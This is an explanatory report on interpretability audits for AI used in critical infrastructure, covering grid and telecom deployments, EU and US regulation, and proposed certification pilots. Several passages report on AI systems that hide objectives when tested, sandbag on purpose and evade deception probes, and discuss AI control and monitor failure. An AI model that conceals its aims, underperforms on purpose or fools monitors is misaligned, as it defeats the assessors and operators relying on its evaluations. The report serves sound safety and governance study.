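# Interpretability audits as an assurance requirement for AI in critical infrastructure

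## What an interpretability audit is and where infrastructure uses AI

An interpretability audit is an independent examination of a model's internal workings to support or refute a stated claim about the model. The auditor studies the numbers inside the model, whereas an ordinary test feeds it inputs and scores the outputs. The claim might be that a network that finds runways in camera images relies on the shape of the runway and not on the colour of the sky, or that a language model in a control room has no hidden objective. Otherwise it is an audit in the usual sense, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards.

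Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure endangers life or essential services, such as power, water, transport and communications. People who run or regulate these systems want assurance, which is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement, based on evidence others can check. For AI, most of that evidence is behavioural, meaning that it comes from outputs alone, such as test scores and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs). *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and security in critical infrastructure, includes explainability and interpretability among five assurance criteria because operators see only part of what their systems are doing, vendors disclose little, and control-room staff tolerate few false alarms.

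### Where infrastructure uses AI

Infrastructure operators have used machine learning for years, mostly out of public view. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, a guide to AI in the systems that control physical equipment. According to the guide, small predictive models run close to the machinery, where they spot anomalies, balance loads and give early warning of failing parts. Language models mostly run further away, on business networks, often with data exported from the plant. The questions an auditor should ask depend on what a model's output can do, so it is useful to distinguish three kinds of model on that basis.

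An **embedded network** is a neural network with one narrow task inside a larger engineered system, such as locating a runway in an image, forecasting load or detecting a fault. Open Climate Fix announced in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) that its solar forecast had gone live in the control room of NESO, Britain's electricity system operator. The forecaster predicts solar output from satellite images and weather forecasts. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the project's closing report, gives an average error of 650 MW for the model NESO used in 2021, 233 MW for the project's best early network and 190 MW for a later one. (The developer's headline figure of "2.8 times more accurate" seems to be 650 divided by 233, so it measures improvement over a 2021 forecast for the next two hours.) In back-tests, better forecasts also let NESO's reserve-setting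 model hold almost 100 MW less backup, which leaves the grid with less to draw on if the network errs in weather unlike anything in its training data.

A language model can instead **advise operators**. California's grid operator, CAISO, has piloted Genie, a tool from the vendor OATI that helps operators review requests to take lines and generators out of service for maintenance. Genie flags odd requests, answers questions about procedures and recommends next steps, while operators keep the final decision, according to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Operators were testing its parts one at a time in July 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that the tool is now in production and works through more than 500 next-day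 requests in under eight minutes each night. These are the vendor's figures, as Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI. OATI calls the tool's parts "agents", but for the purposes of an audit the tool is advisory as long as a reviewer decides. This gives some protection, because a fault in the tool can affect the grid only if a person acts on its output, but the agencies' guide warns that operators come to rely on such tools and lose the skill to work without them.

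**Agents** act on the system themselves. Deutsche Telekom switched on one called RAN Guardian in its German mobile network in November 2025. One component, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 model, searches public sources for coming events and estimates the crowds. Another checks whether nearby antennas can carry the traffic, and a third makes changes such as reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations. Deutsche Telekom (2026) reports that the agent autonomously triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February carnival season, 611 mobile sites served about 130 events. Five sites hit peak load, and the agent adjusted them.

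The agencies' guide advises against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology, and by "safety" it means physical safety. Rebalancing antennas probably doesn't involve physical safety, but using the same design in a substation would.

### What there is to look at inside a model

*Weights* are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what a neural network computes. They stay the same from one input to the next and make up most of what a vendor ships when it delivers a model.

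*Activations* are the intermediate values a network computes while processing one input. The solar forecaster uses the same weights for every satellite image but computes new activations for each one. An auditor who can read the weights and activations has white-box access.

A *probe* is a small classifier that an auditor trains to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether cloud is thickening over the south-west. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out.

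*Activation patching* addresses that gap by replacing or removing activations to see whether the model's output depends on them. An auditor might run the forecaster on data from a clear morning and a cloudy one, copy a few activations from the clear run into the cloudy run, and check whether the predicted output rises. If it does, the forecast depends on information in those activations.

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so an auditor learns little by reading units one by one. *Dictionary learning* instead splits each list of activations **z** into a sum of directions, **z** ≈ x₁**d**₁ + x₂**d**₂ + …, in which nearly all the x values are zero for any one input. The hope is that people can name the few directions with nonzero values. Sparse autoencoders are one form of this method. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability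 for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, applied dictionary learning to a network that locates runways and found some directions that tracked the structure of the runway and others that tracked the visual style of the image.

### What an interpretability audit is not

Engineers already have tools that explain a model's outputs, but people can easily mistake these for tools that examine its internal workings. The best known is probably SHAP, which Wala (2024), in *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, describes as a method from cooperative game theory that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. Suppose a toy solar forecaster has two inputs, cloud and hour of day, and predicts 4,000 MW when given neither. Cloud alone moves the prediction to 3,000 MW, the hour alone moves it to 5,000 MW, and the two together give 4,200 MW. Cloud contributes −1,000 MW if added first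 and −800 MW if added second, so its share is the average, −900 MW. The hour's share, calculated the same way, is +1,100 MW. The shares sum to +200 MW, the difference between 4,000 MW and 4,200 MW.

That calculation uses none of the model's weights or activations. Two networks that give the same answers to the same queries therefore get the same SHAP values, even if one has learned how clouds move and the other relies on a quirk of the training data. Barez and colleagues add that different methods of attributing predictions to inputs can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways. Some of these methods are also insensitive to the model's parameters, they note, so their explanations cannot be evidence about the weights.

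These methods are still useful for debugging. A feature-importance study in the NESO project found that six of twelve weather variables held most of the information the forecaster needed, so the team was able to halve its download time and storage. The team still did not know how the network used those six variables, but it did not need to for this purpose.

A language model's own written reasoning is a second source of confusion. Many models write out steps before they answer. These steps can read like a log of the computation, but they are another output of the model and therefore behavioural evidence. They may be accurate, but an auditor can find that out only by comparing them with something else. Barez and colleagues describe models that recognise test-like situations and adjust their behaviour, and such models could presumably adjust their stated reasons too. Citations have a similar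 limit. Khuhro calls Genie auditable because reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation. Reviewers can check the answer against the cited procedure, which is a real safeguard, but this doesn't show how the model computed the answer. The agencies' guide suggests that operators request documentation of decision-making along with AI outputs, but any documentation that a language model writes is also model output.

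Some audits examine companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party audits of leading AI developers' safety and security practices, each with a declared level of assurance that indicates how confident the auditor is. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) separates "process audits" from "technology-oriented audits" and uses the word "assurance" only for the two combined. An interpretability audit is technology-oriented. It is needed because a developer can follow every procedure and still ship a network that relies on an irrelevant cue such as haze, which a review of the developer's paperwork would not reveal. But an interpretability audit also depends on good records, because only they can show that the auditor examined the same weights that run in the control room.

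### How engineers assure ordinary software, and where a network breaks the method

Wala gives the example of a water system rule that starts a pump if the reservoir drops below a certain level. Assuring software like this is laborious but straightforward. Someone writes the rule down as a requirement, with the level set at, say, two metres. A programmer turns it into a line of code, a tester tries levels just above and just below two metres, and a colleague who wrote none of it reviews everything.

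Civil aviation has the most developed version of this discipline, in a standard called DO-178C. Zietsman (2026) describes the standard in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, partly to promote a framework for AI governance documents, though the description does not depend on that framework. DO-178C has five levels of rigour. At the highest, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, engineers must trace in both directions through four layers: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. They must link every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code to a requirement. Code with no corresponding requirement counts as a finding against the applicant even if it works perfectly. Much of the assurance comes from tracing code back to requirements, because this lets a reviewer argue that the software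 does what the requirements ask and nothing else.

The pump rule could be replaced with a network that has learned from ten years of records when to start the pump. The training program is ordinary software and can be traced to requirements well enough, but the weights can't. Training adjusted all of them together to reduce an average error, so nobody wrote any one of them to meet a requirement, and no reviewer can point to the ones that implement "below two metres". Read literally, the rule on untraceable code would make every weight a finding. Zietsman quotes a report from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, that describes the link between requirements and implementation as becoming "statistical rather than deterministic".

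Zietsman also partly blames randomness. Engineers usually build it into language models, so the same question can produce different answers and a tester cannot simply repeat a test. An embedded network with fixed weights normally returns the same number for the same image every time, but it still breaks traceability. The way engineers build networks adds to the difficulty. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between machine learning, in which engineers repeatedly return to the data and retrain the network, and aviation standards that call for documents to pass through fixed stages.

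Valentin and colleagues observe that without traceability, assurance of a network often relies only on a score on data held back from training. They think this cannot be sufficient, and under DO-178C, testing alone cannot show the absence of errors even in ordinary code. The problem is worse for a network because a good score may come from a mechanism that generalises or from a coincidence in the data, and an assessor cannot readily tell which from the test set.

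Wala argues that infrastructure operators should avoid the problem by preferring models that people can read directly, such as decision trees or generalised additive models, which add up one smooth curve per input. Wala cites a comparison on twelve data sets in which additive models came out ahead on five and the gaps in performance were tiny. An assessor should probably ask whether a readable model would do the job before commissioning any audit of internals. This approach is less promising where the input is a satellite image or a camera frame, and it does not work for tasks that need a language model.

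Looking inside the remaining models might recover some of what traceability used to provide. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a page from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, lists possible gains that include finding a model's weaknesses, predicting its future behaviour and investigating accidents. Barez and colleagues count verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that most need internal methods, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested. Valentin and colleagues concede that a full account of a deep network is out of reach, so they test necessary conditions instead. Failing such a condition is good grounds for refusing a network, but a network that passes may still be unsafe. The nine agencies regard it as an open question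 whether explainability tools are adequate for operational technology. What could looking inside a model add to the evidence that assessors already have, and is that enough to justify a regulator requiring it by rule?

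## What rules require today and what has been proposed

No rule in force in the European Union or the United States seems to require evidence from a model's internals before an operator puts AI into critical infrastructure. EU law comes closest because it lets an outside assessor examine a trained model's internals in some cases. Those cases exclude most AI that runs power and water systems, however, and the law's main obligations don't start until December 2027. American law mostly covers the companies that develop the largest models, wherever those models are used. Several groups of researchers want regulators or buyers to ask for internal evidence, but would begin with pilots, funding or purchasing rules.

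### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify through Annex III, a list of uses that includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The EU changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments. Under the new definition, AI is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of functions such as service efficiency, performance optimisation or user assistance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

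A network that closes a valve when it detects dangerous pressure is clearly inside this definition. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which adjusts the mobile network for crowds, is probably outside it, unless a mistake could cut people off from emergency calls. A solar forecast like NESO's might or might not fall inside it if a grid operator in the EU used it. Its purpose is to save money on reserve, but a badly wrong forecast could contribute to a power cut, and power cuts endanger people. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines a system's intended purpose, which gives vendors a lot of influence over which systems count. The recital focuses on purpose, but the test in the article is still what happens when the system fails, so disputes over systems like the forecaster seem likely.

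The Act's definition of a "serious incident" is broader. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the definition includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, even if nobody is hurt. But the duty to report incidents falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems, so a vendor whose optimiser knocks out a network without endangering anyone may not have to report it.

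If an AI system is high-risk under the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III, Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets its provider assess it without an outside body. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. According to the recitals, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that need a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a member state.

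Annex VII of the Act, as quoted by the compliance site Blue Note Logic, gives notified bodies access on a reasoned request to "the training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters". Parameters include a model's weights, which are the raw material of an interpretability audit. The body must first exhaust other reasonable ways of checking conformity, and the Act does not specify what it should do with the parameters once it has them. Article 43 also applies this power to AI in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment and lifts. It is a little strange that a notified body could inspect a network in the safety device of a single pressure vessel when no outsider has to approve a network that protects a whole gas grid from overpressure.

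| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Outside access to the trained model | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component in running water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure | The provider | None required | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product such as pressure equipment or a lift | A notified body, under the product's own law | On a reasoned request, as a last resort | 2 August 2028 |
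| Aircraft, trains and (since July 2026) machinery | Whoever assesses the product under its sector's law | Depends on the sector's law | By 2 August 2028 for machinery, otherwise when sector law adopts them |

The infrastructure duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them by 16 months because the technical standards for compliance and the national enforcement authorities were late. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit before the duties start can keep selling the same type and model without new duties or certification until it significantly changes the design. The recital does not specify whether retraining on new data is a significant change. The answer could determine whether the Act applies at all to a forecaster that its developers retrain every season.

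Articles 13 and 14 sound most like a demand for interpretability. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that Article 14 sets no threshold for how faithful an interpretation must be and no method for checking it. A vendor could therefore comply with a heat map of the pixels that influenced an answer, which would be very weak evidence about how the network works. This seems right, but it isn't obviously a drafting failure, because both articles are meant for the person in the control room, who needs to know when to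 distrust a forecast and can do that without knowing which activations produced it. The articles don't really address what an assessor needs to know when deciding whether to approve the network.

When a vendor builds a high-risk system on another company's model, such as a control-room assistant on a commercial language model, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two companies. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Compliance doesn't currently require evidence from the model's internals, so the model's developer has a good argument for not sharing the weights.

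### Sector guidance and American law

Infrastructure regulators have so far mostly issued guidance. The guide from CISA, the ACSC and their partners is non-binding advice for operators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working in 2026 on a critical infrastructure profile, which would adapt its general AI Risk Management Framework to the sector. The framework is voluntary, and Seth and Sankarapu classify the evidence it accepts as behavioural. The profile would therefore need to go beyond the framework before an assessor could cite it as a reason to examine a model's internals.

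The nuclear regulators of the US, Britain and Canada published joint principles on AI in 2024, but these created no requirement to examine a network's internals. Britain's regulator may not need such a requirement. It expects the operator of a nuclear site to make a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) and can reject a case it finds weak. If a safety case depended on a claim about how a network works internally, an inspector could presumably already ask for evidence of that claim. Ofgem, which regulates electricity and gas in Britain, issued guidance on AI in 2025 that also created no new rules.

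American legislators have concentrated on the developers of the most powerful models. An Illinois act of July 2026 requires audits from January 2028 to check whether developers have complied with their own safety frameworks. If a framework commits the developer to examining a model's activations before release, the auditor can check that somebody did so. A developer that commits only to red-teaming can pass without any evidence from inside the model. Developers therefore decide whether their audits include a check on interpretability work. The act does not cover firms that make small networks for substations.

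Congress is considering more ambitious proposals, none of which is law yet. The newsletter Transformer, in "The strongest AI bills yet" (2026), describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. Evaluators inside a company could examine weights and activations much more easily than outsiders could, but the new regulator would probably decide whether they did interpretability work. Like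 the Illinois act, these proposals cover models based on how powerful they are, so they would apply to a control room only if it used a frontier model.

### Proposals that name internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu make the most developed case for changing this. They reviewed 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary codes, statements of principle, AI companies' own frameworks and one vetoed bill, and asked whether independent evaluators could check what each one covers. Their scale of access has five levels, from lowest to highest: only querying a model and reading its outputs, documents about the model, restricted access to activations and similar data, full access to weights and training data, and inspection by the state under its legal powers. An instrument has an "audit gap" when the evidence it accepts implicitly assumes a higher level of access than independent evaluators can currently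 get.

Three instruments are rated red, meaning that evaluators can't close the gap with the access they now have: the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB-53 (a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers), and SB-1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Sixteen are amber, meaning that special access arrangements might close the gap. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is part green because it is mostly limited to claims that outputs can support. The last instrument, a UN resolution, has no rating.

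These ratings don't quite follow from the definition. The Council of Europe's AI convention accepts behavioural evidence, and evaluators can already get behavioural access, so by the definition it has no gap, yet it is rated amber. Seth and Sankarapu seem instead to compare the evidence an instrument accepts with the evidence its safety claims would need. That comparison is probably more useful, but it requires reading claims into the law. SB-53, for example, requires developers to publish a report on catastrophic risk and to report incidents. The claim that a model has no hidden objectives comes from Seth and Sankarapu, who argue that the report wouldn't mean much without it. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text, and one of those four, on SB-53, wrongly lists no civil penalties (the law allows up to $1 million per violation). They also concede that the gap may be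 partly deliberate, since regulators in many fields settle for documented processes when they can't verify outcomes.

A bigger limitation for infrastructure is that none of the 21 instruments comes from a power, water, transport or nuclear regulator, and the argument is mainly about frontier language models. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability. By that standard, an embedded network such as the solar forecaster would mostly not need an interpretability audit. Valentin and colleagues, who work on runway detection, would disagree because they think a test score alone cannot justify trust in a small network either.

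Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to state explicitly what a model's outputs can and can't establish, and to treat absence claims (that a model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective) separately from claims that tests can settle. They also want evaluators who already get voluntary access to models before release, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to add three kinds of internal evidence: probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after its safety training. They specify this as a voluntary pilot that two independent laboratories could run. They hope that in 2028 a developer's submission under the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models could include a certificate with the results.

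An earlier paper with two of the same authors, *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), argues that private institutions such as certification bodies, insurers and buyers could use evidence about a model's mechanisms. A certifier could repeat a standard set of interventions on each new version to check that the mechanisms still behave the same way. An insurer could examine how robust the safety-critical parts of a network are and price the risk accordingly. A buyer could require in the contract that the vendor show which internal components produced a high-stakes decision.

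Procurement is the most plausible of these for infrastructure in the near term, because a utility can put a condition in a contract without waiting for legislation. Insurance looks harder because an insurer needs to know how often systems with a given internal feature fail, and the paper contains no such data. Sengupta and colleagues admit that the necessary tools, training and institutions don't yet exist at scale. They propose starting with pilot audits of medium-sized open models, and mention regulatory mandates only as something that could later help align companies' incentives.

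*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the US government fund interpretability research, sign research agreements under which companies and agencies would look for weaknesses in high-stakes systems, and prefer interpretable AI in federal procurement. Agencies would apply this preference by counting poor understanding of a system against a bid. The preference could apply directly to some infrastructure, because the federal government owns dams and power lines. But an agency would need to rank bids by interpretability, and the memo acknowledges that nobody has a good way to do that yet.

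The people with the most faith in internal evidence are not asking regulators for an immediate mandate. None of the proposals above includes one, and neither does *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that NIST set up a working group on standards for interpretability and control.

### The argument over a mandate

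The case for requiring interpretability audits is that testing a model's outputs can't rule out a hidden objective. Suppose two language models advise the same control room, and one has a hidden objective that it conceals whenever it seems to be under test. If the concealment is good enough, both models produce the same test record, so an assessor can't tell them apart, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares testing a model for deception by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists. You might learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it.

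The argument holds only for a model that can recognise a test and behave differently, and behavioural tests still provide some evidence if the concealment is imperfect. It hardly applies to embedded networks such as solar forecasters, which don't conceal their behaviour. The worry there is that the network relies on a quirk of its training data and will fail in untested conditions. Engineers can sometimes catch this from outside by changing one input feature at a time. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for large language models, which are also the hardest for auditors to examine. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller-scale patching are feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They call full patching on frontier models of more than 405 billion parameters "aspirational" under the secure conditions they have in mind.

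The most common objection to requiring interpretability audits is that the methods are too immature. Seth and Sankarapu themselves cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler probes, or no better than random baselines, on practical tasks. They reply that narrow methods tied to a particular claim have worked. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers behind these successes had unusually good access, and it's unclear whether an outside assessor could repeat their results under a statute. The methods' immaturity is a better reason to run a pilot than to do nothing, as Seth and Sankarapu conclude.

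Amodei, who runs Claude developer Anthropic, raised a related objection in an April 2025 essay. Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years but thought it made no sense to mandate one yet, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". Amodei instead proposed a light-touch rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage. So a mandate might well have suited the company, which makes the argument against one somewhat more credible.

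Amodei has since called for stricter regulation, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the time for transparency alone has passed. He proposes that qualified third parties be required to test any model above a threshold of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government be able to block a model that fails. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Amodei's proposals include mandatory tests, security standards and incident reports, but no requirement to examine a model's internals. He says he changed his view because the risks have become clear, and he doesn't claim that interpretability is now ready to put into law.

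The EU's experience suggests that this objection is a serious one. Legislators set duties for high-risk systems in 2024, but the standards specifying what those duties required arrived late, and the start date was delayed by 16 months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a regulatory plan from OpenAI. It finds that the plan specifies measurement methods and assessor institutions much less fully than its other parts, though everything else depends on them. One response is to write the standards first, as Bau and colleagues propose. Another is to pass a law that doesn't prescribe a method. Annex VII of the AI Act already gives notified bodies the power to see a model's parameters and lets them decide how to use it. Extending that power to infrastructure systems would be a much smaller step than mandating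 a particular audit. It also wouldn't go out of date when the methods change, though it would be useful only if assessors knew how to use it.

Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", persuasive explanations of a network that fail under scrutiny. A regulator who sees a diagram of a model's "safety circuit" may be reassured more than the evidence warrants. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their own proposal, and they add that a developer could train a model to produce good probe results while the behaviour that matters comes from somewhere else. They reply that no single method should be decisive, because three kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one. This helps, but maybe less than it seems, because all three come from the same model and, under their proposal, the developer supplies them all. A developer who set out to pass could therefore work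 on all three together. Their fallback seems more convincing: if the pilot can't produce reliable evidence, governments should narrow the safety claims they ask for instead of accepting a weaker substitute.

One objection to requiring audits is their cost, which is hard to estimate. Interpretability work takes a lot of computing power and scarce expertise, and Seth and Sankarapu note that the main independent evaluators are mostly in the US and Britain. A water company in a small country would struggle to hire one. But because an audit examines a model rather than a site, a vendor that sells the same weights to fifty utilities could in principle pay for one examination of the internals and share the result. That saving shrinks if each utility retrains the model on its own data. Most embedded networks are also much smaller than frontier language models, so the computing costs, at least, should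 be manageable. A regulator could reduce the total cost further by requiring audits only where a failure would be severe.

The best argument against a mandate for infrastructure may be that engineers can already limit what an untrusted component can do. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure whatever the model recommends. AI researchers call the equivalent for language models "control", which aims to keep risk low even if the model has bad objectives. Seth and Sankarapu answer that they would use both control and internal evidence, because control works only while the safeguards hold and internal evidence is useful only if the finding about the model is right. An operator can probably do without the audit where a simple physical limit covers the hazard. But a relief valve doesn't protect against an advisory model that gives slightly bad recommendations for months,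 all within normal limits, so in that case the operator needs to know something about the model itself.

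## Writing the claim that the certificate will make

An assessor can only certify a claim that names a property, the conditions in which it holds, and a result that would prove it false. Nobody can certify simply that a model is safe. Evidence about the weights alone would not establish this, because the same model may be harmless when it summarises reports in an office and dangerous when a substation operator uses it to decide which switch to open. Even for one fixed job, "safe" covers every way the model could fail, including ways nobody has thought of.

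Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from it. A fragile claim may still be true. "Our probe found nothing" is fragile on the first ground if nobody outside the vendor can run the probe. "The model has no hidden objective, because it passed 10,000 tests" is fragile on the second, since a model that hid its objective during the tests would also have passed. An assessor can apply this definition to a certificate's draft claim before anyone pays for an audit.

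### Five types of claim

Most claims an operator might want fall into five types.

| Type of claim | Are outputs enough? | What internal evidence adds | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance within stated conditions | Yes, if the test cases fairly sample those conditions | A reason to expect similar results in cases nobody tested | An error rate above the stated limit |
| Reliance on the right features | Partly | Evidence that changing the feature inside the model changes the output | An output that ignores the right feature or follows an irrelevant one |
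| Presence of a capability | Yes | Little, unless the model may be hiding what it can do | Strictly, nothing, though repeated failure in serious attempts counts against it |
| Absence of a hidden objective or deception | No | A chance of finding what tests miss | One confirmed hidden objective or deception |
| Error rate of an internal alarm | No, though they help to show which cases the alarm should catch | The alarm's readings, which come from activations | More misses or false alarms than stated, on fresh examples |

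Seth and Sankarapu accept test results for claims about performance, while Valentin and colleagues don't trust a test score alone. Separating the first two types of claim mostly settles this disagreement. A score on a fair sample supports a claim about performance under the sampled conditions, but whether a network has learned the wrong cue is a question about reliance.

Reliance claims are easy to get subtly wrong. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of a unit in a medical model that responds to a patient aged 72. The unit might detect age, risk factors, or any number above 50. An auditor can distinguish the first two by testing a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. A tester without white-box access can vary inputs in the same way, so output tests can partly support a reliance claim. But Barez also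 warns that a model may switch to a stand-in, such as date of birth, after somebody removes the influence of age. The claim should therefore list the stand-ins that the auditor checked.

A single success proves that a model has a capability, but operators more often want a claim that the model *can't* do something dangerous. Google DeepMind made such a claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the argument. To cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and enough awareness of its situation. Tests on proxy tasks indicate that Gemini lacks at least one of these, so it can't cause that harm. The reviewers approve of this approach because it doesn't require proof that the model's objectives are good.

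The argument works only if the model shows its full ability in the tests. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to underperform on maths questions in English and answer normally in other languages. An assessor who tested one of these models only in English would certify an inability that doesn't exist. Inability claims therefore share some of the problems of absence claims, and they also go out of date as developers improve their models.

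Auditors are furthest from being able to show that a model lacks a property. Internal evidence can refute a claim of absence. For example, Barez and colleagues describe models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests missed but researchers detected from activations. Establishing absence from a failure to find anything is much harder. Cooney and colleagues sketched the argument needed for a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of the developer's control". The argument starts from how often a lie detector misses lies in tests and assumes that the detector would do no worse in real use. They identify three gaps in this argument.

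The first problem is that the measurement is circular. To measure the miss rate, researchers need models that they know are lying, so they have to prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says. One of their test models had learned to treat every user as a woman. It used feminine endings when translating into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers could confirm the belief because the model's written reasoning mentioned it, so the test contained only lies that someone could already detect. Second, a capable model might recognise a test of the detector and lie clumsily on purpose. Third, test builders have less computing power and less control over training than a frontier developer, so the lies they plant may be easier to catch than lies that arise in real training.

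The detectors did badly even on these tests. Cooney and colleagues scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly left unflagged, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers instructed models to lie, two kinds of activation probe had median scores of 0.85 and 0.81. On the 13 models trained to conceal something, the medians fell to 0.52 and 0.65. The researchers think such detectors may still be useful as one auditing tool among several.

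For now, an assessor shouldn't sign a claim that the model has no hidden objective. The assessor could defend a claim about the search instead, such as "auditors who found eight of ten objectives planted in copies of this model found none in the original". Another team could check that claim, but estimating how much the result lowers the chance of a hidden objective requires a separate calculation.

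The fifth type concerns an alarm, usually a probe, that runs alongside the model and flags suspicious activations. This claim is harder to certify than it looks, because it consists of two error rates that both depend heavily on the examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on examples unlike their training data. When set to wrongly flag 1% of honest cases, the probes caught 2% to 8% of deceptive ones.

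"Deception" covers several different behaviours. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured probes by AUROC, a score for detectors on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Their best single probe gained 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, gained 0.108. They advise organisations to match the probe to the specific threat they are worried about. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds that some probes presented as deception probes have effectively learned to detect lies. In a control room, such a probe could miss an assistant that misleads an operator without stating anything false, for instance by leaving out an alarm. A claim about a probe should therefore name the behaviour it detects, the examples it was tested on and its false-positive rate.

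### Seth and Sankarapu's pilot

Seth and Sankarapu's pilot is the most specific proposal for turning such claims into a certificate. The developer first states a claim in a fixed form: "The model reliably does X in context C." Their example of X is refusing to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier must be able to decide whether the model did X on held-out test cases that the verifier controls, so claims too vague for that are out of scope.

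The developer then supplies ordinary refusal statistics and three lines of internal evidence, each with a minimum standard:

- A probe predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for X. It must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out scenarios involving concealment.
- A patching experiment identifies components whose removal pushes the refusal rate below a threshold. The effect must be at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal-rate distribution.
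- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe's direction, or the components, emerged during that training. Any change above zero passes.

The verifier or another independent body sets these minimums before the evaluation. The developer and verifier can agree on stricter standards but not looser ones. The verifier then reruns the developer's published code and logs any deviations. It does this in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights and training data confidential.

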